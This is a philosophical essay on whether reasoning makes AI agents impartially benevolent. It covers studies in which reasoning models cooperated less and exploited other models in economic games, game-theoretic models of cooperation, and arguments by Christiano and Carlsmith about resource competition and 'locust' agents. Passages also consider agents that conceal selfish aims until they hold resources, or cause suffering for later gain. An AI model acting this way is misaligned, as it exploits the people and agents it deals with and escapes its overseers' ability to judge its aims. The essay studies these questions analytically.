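Singer's escalator of reason implies that better reasoning should make an agent more impartial. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found something closer to the opposite in economic games. One was a public goods game, in which four players each decide whether to put their points into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. A player who puts in 100 points adds 200 points to the payout, or 50 for each player. The giver loses 50 points overall, and the other three gain 150 between them. An egoist would therefore keep the points, while someone who cared equally about all four players would give them.

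Li and Shirado had models from four companies play this game and the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do better by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate. They compared models that answer directly with models that reason at length first, and ran each combination 100 times. These are the numbers of times the models cooperated:

| Models (without and with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
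|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o and o1 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in their training as well as in how long they reason, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through the public goods game in steps. It cooperated 96 per cent of the time when it answered immediately, and 33 per cent of the time after 15 steps. In one example, however, the last step GPT-4o wrote for itself was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model that sets itself a selfish aim will reason towards a selfish choice, so that choice doesn't show that reasoning made the model selfish.

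Claude is the most informative case because it cooperated almost as often with extended thinking as without it. Reasoning evidently doesn't have to destroy cooperation, and its effect seems to depend on the goals a model acquired in training. That fits the orthogonality thesis better than the idea that reason pushes every agent in the same direction.

Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking a share of the pot while contributing less. GPT-4o also became less cooperative as it played with o1. These are old models, and newer ones may behave differently, but the pattern resembles the three-type model, in which type C gains at type A's expense and everyone ends up with less.

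Cooperation in a game is still only a rough sign of impartial benevolence. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked models about the principle more directly. They adapted the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a psychological questionnaire, and had 15 models rate their agreement with its statements from 1 to 7. Five statements measure impartial beneficence, the view that people should promote the greater good even when that requires personal sacrifice. One is roughly that it is wrong to keep money you don't need if giving it to effective causes could do a great deal of good. The models rated each statement 60 times, with six wordings of the instructions to reduce bias.

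Ten of the 15 models agreed with these statements significantly more than a sample of ordinary people, whose average was 3.65. But in each of these pairs, the larger or later model agreed less:

| Smaller or earlier model | Score | Larger or later model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.49 | Llama 3 70B | 4.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | Mixtral 8x7B | 4.21 |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | Yi 34B | 4.63 |
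| ChatGPT | 4.78 | GPT-4 | 3.64 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 |

Since 4 is the midpoint, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards disagreeing. Marraffini and colleagues also wrote 90 new statements with GPT-4's help and tried them on nine of the models. The gaps between the Llama, Mistral and Yi models shrank but did not disappear.

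These scores don't show that more capable models recognize impartial benevolence as unfounded. Companies may have trained their larger models to answer moral questions more cautiously, and many had not published their models' sizes. The statements are also easier to accept than the strict principle. A mother could agree that she should donate money she doesn't need and still think her own children come first.

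Researchers can isolate the effect of reasoning by comparing the same model with its reasoning switched on and off, as *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) does for five frontier models and 100 moral scenarios. The same comparison could test impartial benevolence by asking each model to divide a fixed benefit between its user and a stranger, while varying how much more the stranger would gain. A strictly impartial model would switch to the stranger as soon as the stranger would gain more.

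Models may also be partial in ways that human questionnaires miss. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that models can become more cooperative when they learn that another agent is similar to them. One of its measures of similarity is how closely two agents agree about 90 utilitarian statements. An agent could therefore favour others because they share its belief in impartiality. But it might also cooperate with similar agents without favouring them, because it expects them to choose as it does and so cooperate in return.

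### Whether an AI's agreement is independent

AI systems might seem ideal for testing de Lazari-Radek and Singer's condition on agreement, since they have no children or siblings and never went through natural selection. If they endorsed impartial benevolence, evolved feelings of their own could not explain it.

But human writing could explain it. Language models learn from text that includes utilitarian philosophy, religious teaching and many appeals to fairness, as well as much partiality. Companies then train them towards answers that people approve of. Marraffini and colleagues tested only chat and instruction-following models, which have had this second kind of training. If a model would have endorsed the principle whether or not it was true, its endorsement fails the condition on origin, just as a belief produced by selection does.

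Agreement among thinkers is much stronger evidence when they reach their views independently. Suppose a careful thinker has a 60 per cent chance of accepting impartial benevolence if it is true and a 40 per cent chance if it is false. Someone who starts with 50 per cent confidence in the principle should have 60 per cent after learning that one such thinker accepts it, and about 98 per cent after learning that ten do, if all ten decided independently. If the ten are copies of one model, they count as one thinker, and confidence should stay at 60 per cent. If the model's training would have made it accept the principle whether or not it was true, confidence should stay at 50 per cent. Models from different companies fall somewhere between copies and independent thinkers, because they learn from many of the same texts.

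*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that language models have coherent values that "go beyond simply parroting training biases". If so, their moral views are more than remembered sentences. But coherence is weak evidence of truth, because an egoist can be perfectly consistent too.

Models may also fail to reflect carefully in the way that de Lazari-Radek and Singer have in mind. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that adding emotion to a scenario systematically shifted models' ratings of how acceptable an act was, especially those of smaller models. Human annotators did not show the same systematic shifts. Models rated acts as more acceptable when remorse was added and less acceptable when relief was added.

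Emergent misalignment, in which a little training on an unrelated subject changes what a model says about right and wrong, does not by itself show that the model's earlier views were unreasonable. A brain injury can likewise change a person's moral views without showing that the earlier ones were unreasonable. Whether a similar doubt applies to the model depends on how it arrived at its views before the extra training, and at present the most likely explanation is that it learned them from people.

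### A more independent test

A better test would start with models that could not have copied the answer. Researchers could train several from scratch on mathematics, science, programming and descriptions of how things work, and leave out ethics, religion, law and most fiction. They would improve the models' reasoning by rewarding only results they could check, such as proofs, and would not have anyone rate the models' moral opinions.

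The researchers would also give three groups of models experience of dealing with other agents. Models in the first group would do best by favouring themselves, those in the second by favouring agents descended from the same copy, who would stand in for kin, and those in the third by treating everyone alike. The researchers would then explain what it means for something to be good for someone, and present egoism, partiality towards kin and impartial benevolence in random order, with equally good arguments for each. They would record which view each model accepted at once, which it accepted after long reflection, and what it did when helping a stranger would leave it worse off.

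De Lazari-Radek and Singer's view predicts that the groups will move towards impartial benevolence as they reflect, including those in which it was never rewarded. Street's view predicts that each group will keep roughly the values its training rewarded and only make them more consistent. If all the groups converged on egoism, it would seem harder to resolve Sidgwick's dualism in favour of benevolence.

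The test would have weaknesses. Ideas about fairness appear in so much writing that some would probably get past the filter, and a model that had read almost nothing about people might not understand what "good" means. The mathematical training could also bias a model towards any principle that treats everyone alike, because symmetrical solutions are often correct in mathematics. A critic could then attribute the agreement to this bias rather than to moral insight. To check, researchers could train another set of models on problems whose symmetrical solutions were usually wrong, and see whether those models still concluded that a stranger's good counts as much as anyone else's.

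## Conditions under which benevolent AI agents could hold their own

An AI agent that reasoned its way to impartial benevolence could still lose out to agents that reasoned equally well and kept more resources for themselves. It would have a better chance if it mostly dealt with agents like itself, if others could see that it was bound to cooperate, or if it put off helping strangers until the competition was over. Governments could also limit the competition. Some of these conditions would protect only cooperation with useful partners, which is much narrower than impartial benevolence.

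### Dealing mostly with agents of the same kind

Assortative matching means that like types meet more often than they would by chance. Kin altruism spreads partly for this reason, since relatives often deal with each other. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, worked out which motives selection would favour at different degrees of assortment. In their model, members of a large population meet in pairs and play a game. Each player acts on its preferences, but its evolutionary success depends on the payoff it gets. Players cannot see each other's preferences or choose their partners.

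The type that selection favours, which they call *Homo moralis*, cares partly about its own payoff and partly about the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does. Let π(x, y) be the payoff from doing x when the other player does y. *Homo moralis* chooses x to maximise

(1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x)

An agent's degree of morality is a number k between 0 and 1. An agent with a k of 0 cares only about its own payoff, while one with a k of 1 does whatever would be best if everybody did the same. This resembles Kant's rule of acting only on principles that one could want everyone to follow.

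Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. *Homo moralis* values its options like this:

| | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | 3 | 3k |
| Defecting | 5 − 4k | 1 |

Defecting against a cooperator yields 5, but would yield only 1 if everyone defected, so *Homo moralis* values it at 5(1 − k) + k, or 5 − 4k. It prefers to cooperate with a cooperator when k is above 1/2 and with a defector when k is above 1/3, so it always cooperates when k is above 1/2.

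The degree of assortment measures how much more likely an agent is to meet a certain type if it belongs to that type. Suppose 10 per cent of agents are benevolent, and a benevolent agent has a 64 per cent chance of meeting another benevolent agent, while a selfish agent has a 4 per cent chance. The degree of assortment is the difference, 0.6. It is 0.5 for siblings and 0 when agents meet at random.

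Alger and Weibull's main result is that the stable k equals the degree of assortment. Suppose a few defectors enter a population of cooperators in which the degree of assortment is s. Each defector meets another defector with probability s and a cooperator otherwise, so its average payoff is 5(1 − s) + s, or 5 − 4s. *Homo moralis* values defecting at 5 − 4k, which is the same amount when k equals s. An agent with that k therefore chooses the action that would give a rare newcomer the highest average payoff, so newcomers can't gain by behaving differently.

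When agents meet at random, s is 0. A few defectors among cooperators then get 5 each while the cooperators get about 3, so defection spreads. The stable value of k is 0, and everyone ends up with 1.

The threshold of 1/2 applies only if agents must choose between cooperating and defecting outright. Alger and Weibull also let them choose at random, for example by cooperating nine times in ten. *Homo moralis* then always cooperates only if k reaches 2/3. If the degree of assortment is 0.6, newcomers who always defect among cooperators get 2.6, less than the cooperators' 3, but newcomers who defect one time in ten get about 3.01. Occasional defection can therefore spread under conditions that would stop constant defection, just as small software errors can spread in Ely and Szentes's model when large ones cannot.

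*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's central result and a way to repair it. It also argues that if players can settle into random choices, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism, in which an agent gives some weight to the other player's payoff. In this prisoner's dilemma the two motives produce much the same behaviour, because an altruist that weighted the other player's payoff at more than 2/3 of its own would also always cooperate.

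Neither motive amounts to impartial benevolence unless assortment is complete. Suppose each agent is equally likely to be the driver or the stranger on the winter road, and that the driver loses c by stopping while the stranger gains b. *Homo moralis* stops when k × b is greater than c, which is Hamilton's rule with k in place of relatedness. If k is 0.6, it gives up 1 when the stranger would gain 5, but not when the stranger would gain 1.5. Impartial benevolence favours stopping in both cases. Selection would support impartial benevolence only if k were 1, which means that agents met only their own type.

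Even an agent with k = 1 considers only the players in the game. Two such agents selling the same product might keep their prices high because each does best if both do so. They would be cooperating perfectly, but their customers might lose more than the sellers gained. An impartially benevolent agent would also count the customers' losses.

AI agents might have more opportunities than people do for assortment, meaning that they interact mainly with their own kind. A firm could run thousands of copies of one model that mostly dealt with each other, or a marketplace could admit only agents that had passed a test of benevolence. But selfish agents would then gain by passing the test. Ao and Wu describe work by the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who argue that successful signals attract mimics and so become less informative. If agents could reliably recognise their own copies,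 selection would favour agents that were partial to their own line and helped only those copies.

### Agents that cannot defect

An agent could also attract cooperation by making itself unable to cheat. Ao and Wu model this idea in a theoretical preprint, in which people meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, each using one of two AIs. One AI, which they call moral, can only cooperate, while the other lets its user choose. Each player sees which AI the other has chosen before either acts.

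Some of the people are selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, who cooperate when they expect the other side to cooperate. They get the same material payoffs as selfish people but also enjoy mutual cooperation, which Ao and Wu represent as an extra benefit. Nobody can tell which type another person is.

With the same payoffs as before and an extra benefit of 3, a conditional cooperator values mutual cooperation at 6. Suppose first that nobody has an AI and that she expects the other side to cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is worth 6p to her, and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), so she cooperates only if p is at least 1/2. Selfish people always defect, so at least half the population must be conditional cooperators before any of them will cooperate.

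The moral AI lowers that requirement. A conditional cooperator who sees that the other side cannot defect will cooperate, because she gets 6 from cooperating and 5 from defecting. If conditional cooperators make up a share x of the population, the first person to adopt the moral AI can expect 6x. If she doesn't adopt it, everyone defects and she gets 1. So adopting it is worthwhile when x is above 1/6.

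However, selfish people can also see who has a moral AI, and they defect against its users. Suppose that 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators. By Ao and Wu's formula, 70 per cent of them adopt the moral AI. The others keep the unconstrained AI, cooperate with anyone who has a moral AI, and defect against everyone else. The average material payoffs are:

| | Without the moral AI | With the moral AI |
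|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 1 | about 1.31 |
| Selfish people | 1 | 2.12 |

Conditional cooperators and selfish people both gain from the moral AI, but selfish people gain more. Ao and Wu assume that the type with higher material payoffs becomes more common over time, for instance because others imitate it. The share of conditional cooperators then falls from 40 per cent towards 1/6. As it falls, fewer people want the moral AI, until nobody uses it and everyone defects again. Without the moral AI, the two types would have had equal payoffs, so the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40 per cent.

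In this model, people's preferences change while the AI, which need not have any, stays the same. It disappears because the people who wanted it become too rare. This differs from Hendrycks's argument that moral constraints put an AI at a disadvantage, since here people choose the AI because of its constraints.

Ao and Wu also examine what happens if people do not always see which AI the other side is using, if the moral AI sometimes fails, and if people can refuse to interact. With the same payoffs, the results are:

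| Version of the model | Where the fall in conditional cooperators stops |
|---|---|
| Original | 1/6 of the population |
| People see the other side's AI half the time | 1/3 |
| The moral AI leaves its user free to defect one time in five | 1/7 |
| People can refuse to interact | Depends on what people expect of each other |

If people often fail to notice a moral AI, it brings its users less cooperation, so they give it up sooner. This leaves more conditional cooperators in the population. An occasional failure has the opposite effect. People keep using the AI for longer because other conditional cooperators still trust it and its user sometimes escapes exploitation or takes advantage of someone else.

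Letting people refuse to interact could prevent the decline altogether. Suppose people who don't interact each get 0.5. Everyone might adopt the moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone who used the unconstrained one. A selfish person who switched to the unconstrained AI would then find no partners and get 0.5 instead of 3. With everyone using the moral AI, both types would get 3, so selection would no longer act against conditional cooperators.

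But people might settle into other equilibria, and in some of them selfish people still do better, even when conditional cooperators make up only between 1/12 and 1/6 of the population. In the original model, nobody would use the moral AI at that level. Ao and Wu prove that selfish people do at least as well as conditional cooperators in every equilibrium, so refusal can stop the decline but not reverse it. They do not predict which equilibrium people would reach. A marketplace that admitted only constrained agents from the beginning might help people reach the equilibrium in which everyone cooperates.

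Buyers would need a way to check the constraints. Ao and Wu mention the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard under which an agent publishes a card describing its provider, version and capabilities. The card does not yet certify what the agent cannot do.

Ao and Wu also cite a 2004 paper by Tennenholtz in which players submit computer programs that can inspect each other before they act. Such programs can sustain cooperation even when two players meet only once. For example, a program could cooperate only with programs that would cooperate in return, so defectors could not exploit it.

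An impartially benevolent agent resembles Ao and Wu's moral AI more than it resembles a conditional cooperator. If the other side defects, cooperating gives the two players 5 in total and defecting gives them only 2, so the benevolent agent cooperates. It would also be reluctant to refuse, because being exploited produces a total of 5 and refusing produces only 1. It would have to refuse for the sake of the effect on other people's behaviour over time, since a world without refusals would soon contain few cooperators.

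A commitment succeeds because others respond to it. A developer could bind an agent to help stranded strangers as well as to deal honestly, but a stranger who never met the agent again could give it nothing in return. Buyers would have a reason to prefer an agent that dealt honestly but didn't stop to help strangers. Commitment can therefore preserve cooperation with trading partners, but it doesn't protect benevolence toward people with nothing to offer.

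### Competing now and helping later

An agent might avoid the competitive disadvantage of helping strangers by postponing the help. In *Why might the future be good*, Paul Christiano (2013) argues that selection need not favour selfishness among agents that plan far ahead. One agent may want to fill the universe with happy people and another with copies of itself. Both need resources first, so both will try to acquire and defend them. They need not behave differently until they decide how to use those resources.

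Suppose that three agents each start with 100 units of wealth, earn 5 per cent a year, and spend a fixed share of their wealth each year:

| Agent | Yearly spending | Wealth after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent agent that gives now | 5% on strangers | about 78 |
| Selfish agent | 2% on itself | about 1,740 |
| Benevolent agent that waits | Nothing | about 13,150 |

The agent that gives now falls far behind the selfish agent, but the one that waits ends up with more than seven times as much as the selfish one. Christiano concludes that selection favours patience. He thinks people's selfish preferences are mostly about the near future, so the preferences that last will be mainly altruistic. He admits his impressions of what people want in the long run come largely from academics and intellectuals. He also thinks altruists would be responsible for most of the future's value even if they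 controlled only 1 per cent of its resources, so they would not have to outcompete everyone else.

According to Christiano, animals have not evolved in this way because they rarely plan for the distant future and cannot pass on their values reliably. Parents cannot choose their children's values, and a charitable foundation that hires new staff gradually takes on the values of the people available to hire. He expects this to change if people or machines can decide what the next generation of machines will value.

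Most AI agents today work for someone else and have no wealth of their own to save, so their owners would have to do the waiting. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. A security guard may protect children because their parents care about them, whatever the guard's own values. Similarly, a charity could use an agent that bargained hard on its behalf and then give the profits to strangers. Impartial benevolence would then survive in the people who ran the charity, and the agent would not need it.

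Waiting is compatible with impartial benevolence if it does more good in the end. But it doesn't help the stranger on the winter road, who may freeze tonight. Developers also could not easily tell whether an agent that waits is benevolent, because an agent that plans to help everyone in a century may, until then, behave exactly like one that plans to help only itself.

### Objections to waiting

**Value drift.** If benevolent agents behave like selfish ones, selection neither removes their benevolence nor preserves it. Suppose companies replace their agents every month and, each time, one in a thousand benevolent agents loses its benevolence for good. After a century, only about 30 per cent would still be benevolent, even though the selfish agents had no advantage.

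Computers can copy a program exactly and correct errors in the copies, so AI agents could in principle avoid this loss. But AI companies usually release new models instead of copying old ones, and each new model gets its values partly from new training. Like the staff of Christiano's foundation, the new models may bring in the values of the surrounding society. A company that kept the same model for a century would avoid this problem but soon fall behind its rivals.

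A commenter on Christiano's essay similarly objected that systems that plan far ahead and keep the same values may be too inefficient to survive against other designs, at least in the time people have to build them. Christiano had argued that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, and could probably win only through an irreversible act, such as killing everyone else. But an inefficient planner could lose its resources before that weakness mattered.

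**Patience without benevolence.** In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) points out that altruists are not the only people who care about the distant future. Religious and political fanatics do too, and their ideas may spread faster. He illustrates this with a model in which each group grows at its own rate:

| Group | Starting share | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists who care about the distant future | 1% | 1.5 |
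| Fanatics | 0.2% | 1.8 |
| People who care mainly about the near future | 98.8% | 1 |

The altruists' share rises to just over 20 per cent and then falls as the fanatics take over. Crawford grants that no fanatical group is likely to grow faster than altruists forever, but he thinks it equally implausible that altruists would always grow faster than every fanatical group.

The result can also favour altruists. Crawford describes another case in which ten fanatical groups take turns growing. In each period, one group grows at a rate of 2 while the other nine shrink at a rate of 0.8. Altruists grow steadily at 1.5, so one fanatical group is always growing faster than they are. The altruists still eventually outnumber the fanatics, because each fanatical group loses more in its nine bad periods than it gains in its good one.

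An AI agent that wanted to fill the universe with copies of itself could be the equivalent of a fanatic. It could be just as patient as an impartially benevolent agent. It might also act sooner. Crawford thinks altruists hesitate before drastic steps because they are more aware that they could be wrong about the consequences or about their own values.

The argument for waiting depends on what Carlsmith and others call the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy whatever strategies their competitors use. Carlsmith gives several reasons why this may be false. An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't copy a strategy that requires lying or stealing. If the most successful strategy causes great suffering, a benevolent agent has a reason to avoid it that its rivals don't share. An agent that cares about humans may also have to protect them while it competes, which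 its rivals don't have to do.

Impartial benevolence does not always forbid such strategies. Suppose an agent could gain a large advantage by causing 10 units of suffering now, and hoped to use that advantage to do 1,000 units of good later. If it cared only about the total, it would cause the suffering as long as it was more than 1 per cent confident of doing the good. It would keep its principle but treat people ruthlessly, perhaps for centuries. If it lost its benevolence before it began to help, the suffering would produce none of the intended good.

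Waiting to help strangers makes sense only if helping eventually becomes safe, which may never happen if competition never ends. If an agent gives strangers 1 per cent of its resources each month and an otherwise identical rival gives nothing, the agent's resources fall to half of its rival's in less than six years. The agent can safely do this only if the rival cannot use its advantage to take what the agent has left.

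Carlsmith's most worrying example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent would destroy a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wants to make paperclips wouldn't, because it has some use for the galaxy. A benevolent agent that copied the locust would have nothing left to give anyone, but if it didn't, it might lose the competition for resources.

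Waiting could still succeed in space. Instructions to help others on arrival would add very little to a spacecraft's load, so they would hardly slow it down. The expansion of the universe also puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so a race to settle new ones would eventually end. Benevolent agents could then use the galaxies they held, if they could defend them. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident some people are that defence would be easier than attack in space. A commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defence would be easier, and so estimated that leaving locusts entirely unrestrained would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value.

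None of this would help an agent competing for customers on Earth. New firms and new models keep appearing, so there is no obvious point at which the agent could stop competing and start helping others.

### Limiting the competition

If benevolent agents can't win or wait out the competition, their remaining option is to change its rules. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes scenarios in which evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. Bostrom argues that, under certain conditions, the only remedy may be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits help future intelligent beings succeed.

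A small change could reverse the direction of selection. In the three-type model, acting on impartial benevolence lowers an agent's fitness by 0.05, so a rule that lowered selfish agents' fitness by more than that would give benevolent agents the advantage. If inspectors caught one selfish agent in ten, the fitness penalty for each agent caught would have to be greater than 0.5.

A government would have difficulty deciding what to punish. Inspectors can look for fraud or theft, but a selfish agent that drives past a stranger may have broken no rule, and inspectors would seldom know that it could have stopped. The government could instead reimburse agents for the cost of helping. That would remove the disadvantage of benevolence, but it would also attract agents that helped only for the money and drove on when nobody could check whether they had stopped. If an agent came to believe in impartial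 benevolence because a government rewarded that belief, the belief would also fail de Lazari-Radek and Singer's condition on origin.

The rules would also have to cover almost everyone. If one country required its agents to spend a tenth of their resources on strangers, agents from other countries could take over its markets. Whether countries or agents would agree to common rules depends on what they want. Carlsmith separates cases in which competition leaves everyone worse off from cases in which some competitors like the result. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer to spend less on weapons, so they have a reason to make and enforce an agreement. A locust has no such reason, because it wants only growth and consumption. Others would have to prevent people from creating locusts, or stop locusts from becoming powerful.

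Carlsmith thinks this could require limits on reproduction, space colonisation, technology or military power. He finds such measures frightening. A government strong enough to enforce them everywhere could become totalitarian, or protect its own position and end experiment and growth. It would also need great foresight, since selection happens at many levels at once, including inside the government. Officials who valued power for its own sake might rise faster than those who wanted it only to protect others.

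The case for taking these risks depends on how bad unlimited competition would be. Carlsmith suggests that a world of locusts might not be completely worthless. Locusts would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and fight each other, and intelligence might bring consciousness. They might also cooperate when it was useful. But he doubts that they would be kind to the weak, who have little to offer in return and for whom impartial benevolence makes the greatest difference.

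Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, at least on competition from locust-like agents. A member of his audience suggested simply banning locusts and allowing every other kind of value. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if only a few kinds of agent had to be controlled, but said people would still have to consider the other ways good values could be at a disadvantage. A ban on locusts would not stop customers from preferring agents that take their side against strangers, so impartially benevolent agents would still have to compete with honest but partial ones.
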